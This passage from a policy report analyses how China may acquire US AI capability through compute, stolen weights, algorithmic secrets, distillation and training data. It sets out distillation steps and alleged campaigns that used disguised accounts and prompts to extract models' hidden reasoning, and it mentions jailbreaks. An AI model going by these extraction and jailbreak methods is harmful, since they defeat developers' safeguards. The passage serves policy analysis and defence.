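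Research also needs more computing power each year. Computation per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding nine innovations that needed almost none, and hardware grew 2.1-fold. If both trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and, unless it needs almost no computation, 10²⁴ operations. Under the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company can rent 760 H100s abroad without the provider needing a licence, which is not far below 1,000. At 40 percent efficiency, those chips would take about five and a half weeks to do 10²⁴ operations, so the company could run a few large experiments but not hundreds.

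Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, seem to reach a less reassuring conclusion for anyone short of chips. They distinguish *compute-independent* advances, which give similar gains at any scale, from *compute-dependent* ones, which help little or do harm on a small cluster but become valuable on a large one. They measure each gain by dividing the compute an older method needs by the compute the new one needs to reach the same performance.

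In the case studies, the most famous advances were compute-dependent. The best earlier system for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, and a Transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a 23-fold reduction. The estimated overall gain was 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer and about 7-fold for mixture of experts. Compute-independent advances included FlashAttention, which computes the same result as standard attention with less memory traffic, and a better way to encode each word's position in a text.

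Sanderson and colleagues also trained small language models at two sizes. Compute-independent methods together gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold at both sizes. Compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and roughly matched the older methods on the larger ones. This fits their theory, but the experiments were too small to show a clear advantage for compute-dependent methods, so the evidence for large gains comes from comparisons between other people's models.

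The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because one measures how much hardware it takes to discover a method and the other measures the scale at which the method is most useful. The Transformer's inventors, for example, used about a hundredth of the hardware in Barnett's eight-chip limit, but developers got its greatest benefits years later from much larger clusters. A rival with few chips can therefore discover such a method, or read about it, and still gain less from it than the leader does.

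Some algorithms help more at larger scale, but Chinese developers are already well past the scale at which this would hurt them most, at least with today's methods. Sanderson and colleagues put the largest benefits of mixture of experts above 10²³ operations, and DeepSeek-V3 used over thirty times that. If export controls had kept DeepSeek below 10²³, scale dependence would be a strong argument for the controls. For now, they are more likely to hold back Chinese companies by limiting how many experiments they can run.

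Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models that effect with a simple formula: the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. By this formula, a country with equally good researchers and a fifth of the compute would make progress about half as fast (0.2^0.45 ≈ 0.48). The exponents are one modeller's guess, but they suggest a much larger effect than Barnett's conclusion does.

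Chinese models have not fallen further behind every year, as they would have if Chinese algorithms improved at half the American rate, and the gap seems to have narrowed since early 2025. Either the formula exaggerates the importance of compute, or Chinese developers get many of their methods and training examples from American companies. Published research explains at least part of why the gap hasn't kept growing. Chip controls can slow a rival's own discoveries, but they don't stop its researchers from reading published work.

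### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

A company can keep its model weights on a few well-protected servers, and the files are so large that copying one takes time and may attract attention. Algorithmic insights are spread across code, planning documents, chat messages, slides and the memories of everyone who works with them. Some are short enough to explain in a few sentences, and experts whom RAND consulted said that even an idea as valuable as the one behind the Transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect.

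Outsiders can also infer some insights from a finished product. When a company releases a model that reasons at length before it answers, competitors immediately know that the approach works. But a subtle change to the training process may leave no visible trace.

RAND groups the threats into nine categories, including hacking, pressure on employees, compromised suppliers, and workplace surveillance. The experts worried most about people, especially staff who reveal something by accident, although American prosecutors have also pursued employees for deliberate theft. AI tools add a newer risk, because a coding assistant with access to all of a company's files may expose one team's secrets to another.

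The report sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. They are cumulative, so a company at level 4 also needs everything in levels 1 to 3 and suitable protection for its model weights.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Main measures | Burden on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 and a few days | Basic access controls and monitoring | Very small |
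| 2 | A skilled individual with up to $10,000 and several weeks | Encryption, staff training, informal limits on sharing | Small |
| 3 | Ten professionals with up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, document labels, checks on staff, no personal devices | Noticeable |
| 4 | 100 specialists with up to $10 million, a year and state support | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, limits on travel and remote work | Severe |
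| 5 | 1,000 specialists with up to $1 billion, several years and state support | Isolated sites, government-style vetting, no remote work, possibly housing on site | Security comes before convenience, even in emergencies |

*Compartmentalisation*, dividing knowledge so that each person sees only what the job requires, is central to levels 2 to 5. At level 2, a team avoids telling the whole company about sensitive work. Level 3 adds written lists of who may enter each compartment and systems that enforce them. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy who gets hired should reach only one. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the equipment for each may come from different suppliers.

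This is a serious problem for AI research, where good ideas often come from combining work from different areas. Suppose a new network design works well on code but badly on mathematics. The cause may be the design, the training data or the reinforcement learning, and a researcher who can see only one of them may never find it. Colleagues also can't catch each other's mistakes as easily, and one team may unknowingly repeat another's failed experiment.

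RAND doesn't estimate how much strict security would slow research, but if it slowed a company's algorithmic progress by a fifth, the company would lose 2.4 months of progress every year. The security would improve the company's position relative to a Chinese competitor only if it prevented leaks that would speed up that competitor by more than 2.4 months a year. Level 2 is almost certainly worthwhile on this reasoning, and level 3 probably is for the leading companies. Levels 4 and 5 are much harder to justify for ordinary improvements, though a company might use them for a few exceptional ones.

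These levels rest mainly on the judgement of 20 experts whom RAND consulted from May 2025, rather than on measurements of what stopped actual thefts. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2. Some with a computer security background doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence services thought them essential against a foreign state. Both groups accepted that the strictest measures would greatly disrupt research. RAND also expects companies to need years, and perhaps government help, to reach the top levels, so a company that waits until it has a secret worth that much protection will have started too late.

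### China's algorithm controls and the TikTok sale

American export law does little to protect AI methods. It can cover secret software and technology, but the Commerce Control List has no general entry for methods of training language models. In 2018, BIS asked whether it should control a long list of AI techniques, including neural networks. In January 2020, it restricted one narrow type of program, which helps train neural networks to analyse satellite images. The control on model weights, which BIS repealed in November 2026, never covered the methods used to produce them.

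An unpublished training method can still need an export licence because of who receives it. BIS put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025, so an American company would generally need permission to give it such a method. The same company could usually share the method with an unlisted Chinese developer, though few would want to. The basic weakness of export licensing here is that it restrains owners who are willing to transfer a secret, while the main dangers are publication, which the law exempts, and theft, which is already a crime.

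China has gone further, and TikTok became a prominent test of its rules. In August 2020 President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of TikTok, its short-video app. Two weeks later China's commerce and science ministries updated their list of restricted technologies for the first time since 2008. They added technology for recommending personalised content based on data analysis, which plainly described the system that chooses videos for TikTok's users. ByteDance would need a Chinese licence to transfer that system abroad.

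The listing gave Beijing a veto over the sale of TikTok's most valuable part, the recommendation algorithm. That sale never happened. In 2024, Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok in the United States and barred the new owner from cooperating with ByteDance on the algorithm. ByteDance still did not sell. When the American and Chinese governments agreed on the outline of a deal in September 2025, a Chinese official said it included licensing the algorithm.

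A mostly American-owned joint venture took over TikTok's US business in January 2026, with ByteDance keeping 19.9 percent. The venture said it would retrain the recommendation system on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. Some members of Congress had already objected that licensing the system could leave the app dependent on ByteDance. A licence can let a buyer run a system without teaching its engineers how to design the next one, so Beijing seems to have given up less than it would have in an outright sale.

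Export law worked unusually well for Beijing in this case, for reasons that don't apply to most AI research. ByteDance also wanted to keep its algorithm, so the government didn't have to force an unwilling owner. The American buyers needed a working service with continuous updates, which they couldn't get by copying a few ideas. And the transfer was a public deal worth billions of dollars, so it couldn't be hidden from officials. None of these conditions holds when an engineer describes a training method from memory to a friend at another company.

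The listing let Beijing keep some control over ByteDance's system, but it didn't keep competitors from building similar products. Instagram and YouTube launched short-video services in 2020 and developed their own ways of choosing what to show. In 2022 ByteDance's own researchers published a paper on Monolith, a recommendation system that learns from users' behaviour almost immediately.

### How long a secret lasts

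A secret method loses its value when a rival discovers it or a better method replaces it. RAND calls the time until then the method's *shelf life* and says it can range from weeks to years. Nobody has measured a typical shelf life for AI methods, partly because companies seldom reveal when they first had an idea.

Reasoning models are one of the few cases where public dates show how quickly a competitor followed. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained to work through problems at length. It kept the details of the method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released a preview of a reasoning model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after the o1 preview, DeepSeek published R1 and described how it had used reinforcement learning to train the model.

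Four months is probably too short an estimate of how long such a secret lasts, because OpenAI had worked on its method well before the release. DeepSeek may also have learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. But the case still shows how much a competitor can learn from a successful product, because once o1 existed, every laboratory knew that this line of research was worth funding.

Secrets can last much longer when nobody outside knows what to look for. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a form of public-key encryption in 1973. It stayed secret for about four years, until three researchers at MIT independently discovered the same method, now called RSA after their initials, in 1977. IBM's engineers knew about *differential cryptanalysis*, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, by 1974 and kept it secret at the request of the US National Security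 Agency. Academic researchers published it about sixteen years later, in 1990.

AI methods are unlikely to stay secret for long. Thousands of people now work on the same problems, often with similar chips and after reading the same papers, and they change employers. Trade secret law doesn't prevent rediscovery, since a competitor is free to use a method that it finds independently. A secret that depends on an enormous experiment may last longer, because fewer laboratories can afford to repeat it. Chip controls could therefore help American companies keep such secrets longer.

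A stolen method also gives the thief an advantage only until the thief would have found it independently. Suppose a Chinese company has 50,000 chips for training and steals a method that doubles its efficiency. If the gain is the same at every scale, and the company would have taken four months to find the method itself, the theft is worth the use of another 50,000 chips for four months. Smuggled chips would work for years. But a stolen method needs no extra electricity or servers, and the thief can often steal the next method too. Some people therefore argue that secrets deserve more protection than chips.

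Secrets may lose their value faster as AI systems take over more of the research. McCandlish expects that shift to speed up algorithmic progress even if training runs don't grow much. A Chinese company with AI systems that are capable researchers could then rediscover an American method in weeks, if it had enough chips to run them and test their ideas. An American company that compartmentalized the work of its own AI systems would also lose more with every month of delay.

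## Trained models: stolen weights and copied outputs

A finished model, unlike a stolen training method, already contains the results of its developer's chips, data and engineering. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that running a model of that generation costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief with the weights would also need the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), but might be able to infer it from the weights.

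A rival can steal the weights, download them if the developer publishes them, or distil the model.

| | Stolen weights | Published weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival gets | An exact copy | An exact copy | A different model with some of the original's skills |
| What the rival still needs | Chips to run the model | Chips to run the model | A capable model of its own, chips to train it, and access to the original |
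| Whether the owner can prevent it | Only before the theft | Only by not publishing | Partly, by blocking accounts |

An exact copy is also an ideal source for distillation, because whoever holds it can query it for as long as they like without an account that the developer could close.

### Security for weights

RAND's 2024 report introduced the five-level approach that its researchers later applied to algorithmic insights. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists.

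| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Typical protection for weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Ordinary security, such as strong passwords and software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt | Encrypted storage and limits on who can reach the weights |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Few copies, interfaces that resist copying, checks on staff |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | Isolated machines that keep weights encrypted even during use |
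| 5 | Those services' highest-priority operations | Fully isolated networks, and hardware that can run a model but not release its weights |

Most people who work with a model never need to read its weights, so a company can keep them behind an interface that returns only answers. The size of the weights file also helps. If a company let only one megabyte a second leave the servers that hold the weights, a thief would need 32 days to extract a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The top security level is much harder to reach, and RAND warned that some of the measures it requires could take about five years to develop.

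RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which somebody irreversibly leaked one of the best models of its time. The models were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither leak took sophisticated hacking. Meta had given LLaMA to outside researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases, giving copies to fewer people would probably have helped more than better encryption.

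Companies disclose little about their own security level. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights and a rule that two people must approve access. The controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing, and excluded targeted state operations and sophisticated insiders. That is close to level 3 but falls short on insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year recommended levels 2 to 4 for future models with various dangerous abilities, but did not report the company's current level.

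Outsiders can't easily check such statements, because publishing defences in detail would help attackers. But China's intelligence services belong at level 4 or 5, so a determined Chinese operation could probably have beaten the defences that Anthropic described in 2025.

### The export control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added model weights to the Commerce Control List under Export Control Classification Number 4E091. The entry covered models with unpublished weights that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025). But an exception would have let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export their weights anywhere except to countries under an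 arms embargo, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS also set security conditions for storing the most advanced weights abroad.

The control exempted published weights of any size, as well as closed models weaker than the best published one. The second exemption would have widened every time somebody published a stronger model, so a Chinese company could have freed American weights from control by releasing a better model. With the best downloadable models only months behind the frontier, the control would have covered most American models for less than a year.

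The threshold is also outdated, since it would not have covered most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. BIS never enforced the control, and Morrison Foerster confirms that the November 2026 rule removed ECCN 4E091 from the regulations.

The government can still restrict a particular model without a general rule. BIS can send a company an "is-informed" letter saying it needs a licence for a specific item. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent one to Anthropic about its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the letter unprecedented because it covered access to a model as well as the model itself. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use the models.

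*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched the models off for all customers worldwide because it couldn't verify every user's nationality. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency (NSA) had raised concerns about *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Commerce withdrew the requirement after 18 days.

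The letter showed that Washington can cut off access to a closed model overnight, but it cut off every American customer too. It also fits poorly with BIS's long-standing view that renting out computing power over a network is not an export.

### Published weights

Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can get around a published model's built-in safeguards with further training or jailbreaks. RAND's researchers left published models out of their security levels because guarding one copy achieves nothing when anyone can download another. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks if officials apply them at the right points. Chips are the obvious point to control, since running a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro takes dozens of them.

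A government could instead require developers to get a licence before publishing model weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under American law and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system. The Trump administration has shown little interest in such a system. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that the administration had exempted American open models even from its voluntary safety review.

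For now, American companies probably give China little by publishing model weights. Amazon's downloadable model Ergo is further behind the frontier than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Chinese developers already have something better. That would change if an American company published the weights of a model as good as the best closed ones.

US policymakers have paid more attention to models that Chinese companies publish. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models as retaliation for distillation. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Such restrictions might deter future copying by making it less profitable, but they can't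 remove skills that a Chinese model has already learned.

### Distillation step by step

Distillation requires only the ability to query a model, not a break-in. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. One of the papers, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in November 2024, shows the process on a small scale. The *teacher* was OpenAI's o1, and the *student* was Qwen2.5-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained and published.

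1. Choose questions that exercise the skill the student lacks.
2. Put them to the teacher and save its answers.
3. Keep the useful answers. The Shanghai researchers selected about 5,000.
4. Turn them into training examples. The researchers translated the answers with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, and ended up with 10,750 examples in two languages.
5. Train the student on the examples. It reads each question and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's words more likely.

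This last step takes very little computing power. If each example had 2,000 tokens, one pass through all 10,750 would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, which a single H100 at 40 percent efficiency could do in six to seven hours. The researchers needed so little because they started from Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had already trained on 18 trillion tokens, using nearly a million times as many operations for the 72-billion-parameter version.

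A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that copying outputs appeals to developers short of chips because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. The teacher model answers a hard question once, and the developer can train any number of models on the answer.

Chinese companies have since made distillation routine industrial work, with software to automate it and specialist staff to prepare the examples. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the material, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents that work together on programming problems, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work. Government documents encourage distillation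 as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they don't tell companies to distil American models.

### What distillation transfers

DeepSeek measured the effect on its own models in its January 2025 report on R1. It fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, and the resulting model solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a difficult mathematics competition. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with extensive reinforcement learning, without R1's solutions, solved only 47 percent. R1 itself, with about 20 times as many parameters, solved 79.8 percent. Training on R1's outputs therefore gave the smaller model most of R1's skill at this kind of problem, and worked far better than reinforcement learning alone.

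On a test of graduate-level science questions, the student scored 62.1 percent and R1 scored 71.5 percent. The student was further behind on this test, perhaps because a small model can store fewer facts.

Gudibande and colleagues found a more serious limit in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), when they trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters initially thought the imitations were about as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed almost no improvement on tasks that the examples didn't cover. The imitations had learned ChatGPT's confident style without its accuracy. Models trained this way today are much stronger, but they still learn mainly what their examples contain. A developer that wants a model to do well on all tasks has to collect examples that cover them all or train a better base model first.

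Distillation also doesn't supply the chips to serve customers or show engineers how the original developers built their model. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs elsewhere. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused China of industrial-scale copying but accepted that the copies don't match the full original, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that the White House objected because the copies look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

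### The accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 three American agencies issued a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). (CISA is the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.) It accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists the details for each company:

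| Company | Alleged activity |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
| MiniMax | Extracted reasoning and reinforcement learning data, and tried to manipulate Claude Code |
| StepFun | Took reasoning and coding skills in late 2025 and early 2026 |
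| Z.ai | Extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The companies allegedly disguised their requests by sending them through cloud providers, resellers that remove customer information, and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". If an American company blocked one route, software switched to another. Some prompts asked a model to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had just given. This could expose the step-by-step working that developers hide, which is better training material than the answer alone.

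The agencies also say that DeepSeek's famous training cost of about $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. This is a fair accounting point, but buying the data would not have cost much. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of o1's output in late 2024, so 10 billion tokens would have cost $600,000. If the accusation is true, distillation saved DeepSeek the much larger expense of producing equally good examples itself. DeepSeek wrote in *Nature* in September 2025 that it had not deliberately put OpenAI's output into V3's pretraining data, though some of the web pages it collected contained such text.

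The advisory says only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web rightly points out that Beijing could have known about them without directing them.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a ministry spokesperson who called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. The ministry is right about the technique, which the advisory itself calls legitimate and useful. But the ministry didn't address the allegations about fake accounts and disguised traffic in its reply, and none of the six companies responded to The Next Web's report on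 those allegations.

### Legal status

No American law specifically bans distillation. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training a competing system without permission. A customer who ignores these terms breaks a contract, and one who opens accounts under false names may also commit fraud. American copyright offers little protection because it covers only works with a human author. An American company could sue for breach of contract, but it would struggle to collect damages from a company in China that had bought access through resellers.

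Export law covers some of what a model writes. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that an answer containing controlled technical information, such as a design for missile guidance, is subject to licensing no matter who or what produced it. Researchers at the Law Reform Institute tested models from four American developers, and each produced information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled military data. The article treats the developer as the exporter, even if a user tricked the model into answering. Licensing could matter for weapons but does little against distillation, since most of the valuable training examples are ordinary mathematics and programming, which no export rule covers.

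The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on 22 April 2026, would require assessments of distillation campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from a Washington think tank, recommends that the White House go further and address the connection between distillation and access to advanced chips. Denying chips to a company that distils an American model may be a more effective punishment than a fine it never pays, because the company still needs chips to train its own model.

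### How laboratories respond

The usual countermeasures are to check users' identities, limit each account's use, scan questions for suspicious patterns, and hide the model's detailed reasoning. Companies can also warn each other about accounts they have closed, and the White House memo committed the government to sharing intelligence with the companies.

Limits on individual accounts are easy to evade. According to The Next Web, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to 24,000 fraudulent accounts that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had created. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which an ordinary programmer could reach in a few weeks. Together, the accounts collected more than 3,000 times as many answers as the Shanghai researchers used. A company has to notice that related questions are coming from thousands of accounts, and the proxies make that harder.

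The agencies also suggest giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. A Chinese company that trained on these answers would damage its own model and might not discover why for months. But if a detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand of 10 million honest accounts, 10,000 customers would get worse answers with no way to know, and a student or small business might rely on them. An honest customer who was refused service could at least complain.

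In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that American measures will stop distillation. Anthropic had just accused Alibaba of the largest known campaign against its models, which ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026, months after American companies had publicly complained about earlier campaigns. The better evidence that safeguards help came later, when sources at Z.ai and Moonshot blamed them for delays. Even safeguards that miss some requests take away much of distillation's advantage if they make each good training example slower and more expensive to get. They work best when every leading company adopts them, because a developer that can't get answers from Claude will try Gemini.

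The surest protection is to keep a model private, so that outsiders can't query it and copy its outputs. But the developer then loses the sales that pay for its next model, so few companies would keep their best model private for long.

### Did distillation narrow the gap?

A US official told Reuters that the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. American companies can use their records to count the answers someone took, but not to measure how much those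 answers improved the model trained on them.

The timing fits the official's claim, since the alleged campaigns began in late 2024 and the gap seems to have shrunk since early 2025. Kimi K3's uneven results fit too. It did very well at programming, where American models answer freely, and much worse at hacking, where American companies restrict their models' answers. But Moonshot may have concentrated on programming simply because customers pay for it.

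The small volume of copied text is only weak evidence against the claim. Sixteen million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each would make 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to train V3, but the R1 experiment shows that a model can gain a lot from a small number of good examples. Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger evidence against the claim, since it was only about three months behind despite the tighter safeguards, although it may have benefited from answers that Moonshot had collected earlier.

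The official's exact claim also matters. Distillation can't be the main reason Chinese models are good, since a model must already be capable before it can learn much from another's outputs, and Chinese companies built theirs with trillions of tokens and their own engineering. But the gap has narrowed only a little. By the midpoints of the British AI Security Institute's estimates, downloadable models, the best of which are Chinese, have closed it by about two and a half months since the start of 2025. To explain more than half of that narrowing, distillation would have to account for about five weeks of progress, which is equivalent to a 27 percent increase in effective compute if effective compute grows tenfold a year.

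Distillation could easily have contributed that much, so the official's claim is plausible. But better Chinese algorithms or more rented chips could also have produced a gain of that size. A proper test would compare two versions of the same Chinese model, one trained with answers from American models and one without. Moonshot or DeepSeek could run it, but neither has much reason to publish the result.

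## Training data: what laws restrict and what stays open

A Chinese developer that can't copy answers from Claude or GPT has to find training examples elsewhere, and several American companies have been willing to sell them. The US government limits the personal records that American companies may send to China but places few limits on the material AI developers pay most for.

### Four kinds of data

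Most pretraining text comes from public web pages. A website can block the programs that collect its text, but a Chinese developer can send its requests through an American address or download Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of pages. The US government would have to keep this text from everyone to keep it from China. Developers can protect only what they add, such as their methods for choosing the best pages.

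Fine-tuning uses examples that people write, typically a question with an ideal answer. Reinforcement learning needs tasks whose results can be graded. Programming suits it well because a computer can check whether code runs, as ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) explains. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down exactly what good work must contain. Another AI model can then grade answers against those criteria. Developers often put the tasks in a *training environment*, a simulated workplace where the model being trained can open files, use software and receive a score. Companies that pay for these examples and environments can keep them on private servers, so rivals can get them only through a sale, a leak or a theft.

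Private collections include hospital scans, readings from factory machines and military recordings. OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, had collected 2 million hours of footage by late 2024, according to Reuters. A country at peace can't easily produce anything similar. But private collections like these are most useful for specialised models, such as one that recognises tanks or tumours, and add little to a general language model.

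### The American rule on personal data

The main American restriction on sending data to China is the Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive personal data, 28 CFR Part 202. According to CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, it took effect on 8 April 2025 and lists six countries of concern: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The Department of Justice's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024) prohibits some transactions and restricts others. An American company may not sell bulk data to a Chinese buyer or give such a buyer access to Americans' genomic data. It may hire a Chinese contractor who would see most other kinds of data if the company meets federal security requirements.

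Occidental College and Schellman's *Why Data Protection Is Now a National Security Matter* list the thresholds, which apply to the total over twelve months:

| Kind of data | Rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Genomic data | 100 people |
| Other detailed biological data, such as a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 people's devices |
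| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Names linked to other identifiers | 100,000 people |

The rule still applies if the seller removes names or encrypts the files. CheXpert, a Stanford collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays, covers about 65,000 patients, so an American hospital could not sell a similar collection to a Chinese AI developer. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A person who breaks it wilfully risks up to 20 years in prison.

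The purpose is counter-intelligence. The Department of Justice warns in its fact sheet that hostile countries could "weaponize" Americans' data. A spy could use location records to find out who works at a secret base, or bank records to find an official with debts. The thresholds suit this purpose because the movements of 1,000 people can reveal a military unit, while data on so few people would hardly help anyone train a language model.

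The executive order behind the rule mentions that bulk data could help hostile countries develop AI. But a set of mathematics problems with worked solutions isn't about any person, so an American company can sell it to a buyer in Beijing without breaking this rule, even if the solutions are a trade secret.

### China's data reviews and its websites

China reviews outgoing data more broadly, including data that could affect what its government calls social stability. Since September 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has assessed transfers of "important data" and large transfers of personal data. Under rules relaxed in March 2024, a company generally needs an assessment if it sends abroad personal data on more than a million people, or sensitive data on more than 10,000, within a year.

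These reviews apply to companies that hold data in China. They do not stop a foreigner from reading a Chinese website, but other barriers often do. ARI reports that many Chinese sites block foreign addresses, and that many platforms require a Chinese phone number linked to a government ID. Chinese developers face fewer obstacles on American sites, whose defences mostly target automated collection from any country.

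The barriers affect some kinds of Chinese text much more than others. Posts inside Chinese apps are hard to collect from abroad, but Beijing wants foreigners to read its state media. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Fortune*, describes a study in *Nature* that found evidence of state-controlled media in AI training data and showed that it can influence a model's answers about China. American developers can therefore get plenty of Chinese text, but too much of it may be what Beijing chose to publish.

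The Chinese government also wants to supply more of this material. According to the AI newsletter Forward Future, its National Data Administration announced a plan in June 2026 to build datasets in more than two dozen fields and share them internationally. Developers abroad can already get content that fits "mainstream Chinese values" from state-backed collections such as WanJuan.

### Does China have a data advantage?

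ARI thinks China may be ahead on data overall. China has more than a billion internet users, compared with 316 million in the United States, and over 700 million surveillance cameras. Its government has given domestic researchers a national database of genetic and medical records. Chinese AI companies also face fewer lawsuits. ARI counted about 5 copyright cases over training data in China and at least 47 in the United States.

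For language models, the lawsuits are the strongest part of this argument, because an American developer may have to pay for books or leave them out. The numbers of people and cameras matter much less, because street footage can train a face recognition system but teaches a language model little about law or programming. China's billion users also don't produce one big dataset, because Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance compete and keep their data to themselves. American platforms such as YouTube and Facebook collect data from nearly every country, which ARI accepts is a key American advantage.

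The Chinese government doesn't seem to think China is ahead either, since Forward Future describes the June plan as partly an attempt to narrow the country's data gap with the United States. China more plausibly has an advantage in data from factories and robots. It installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, so its manufacturers can record many more machines at work. But each factory owns its records and may not want to share them with an AI company that also serves its competitors.

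### Examples made to order

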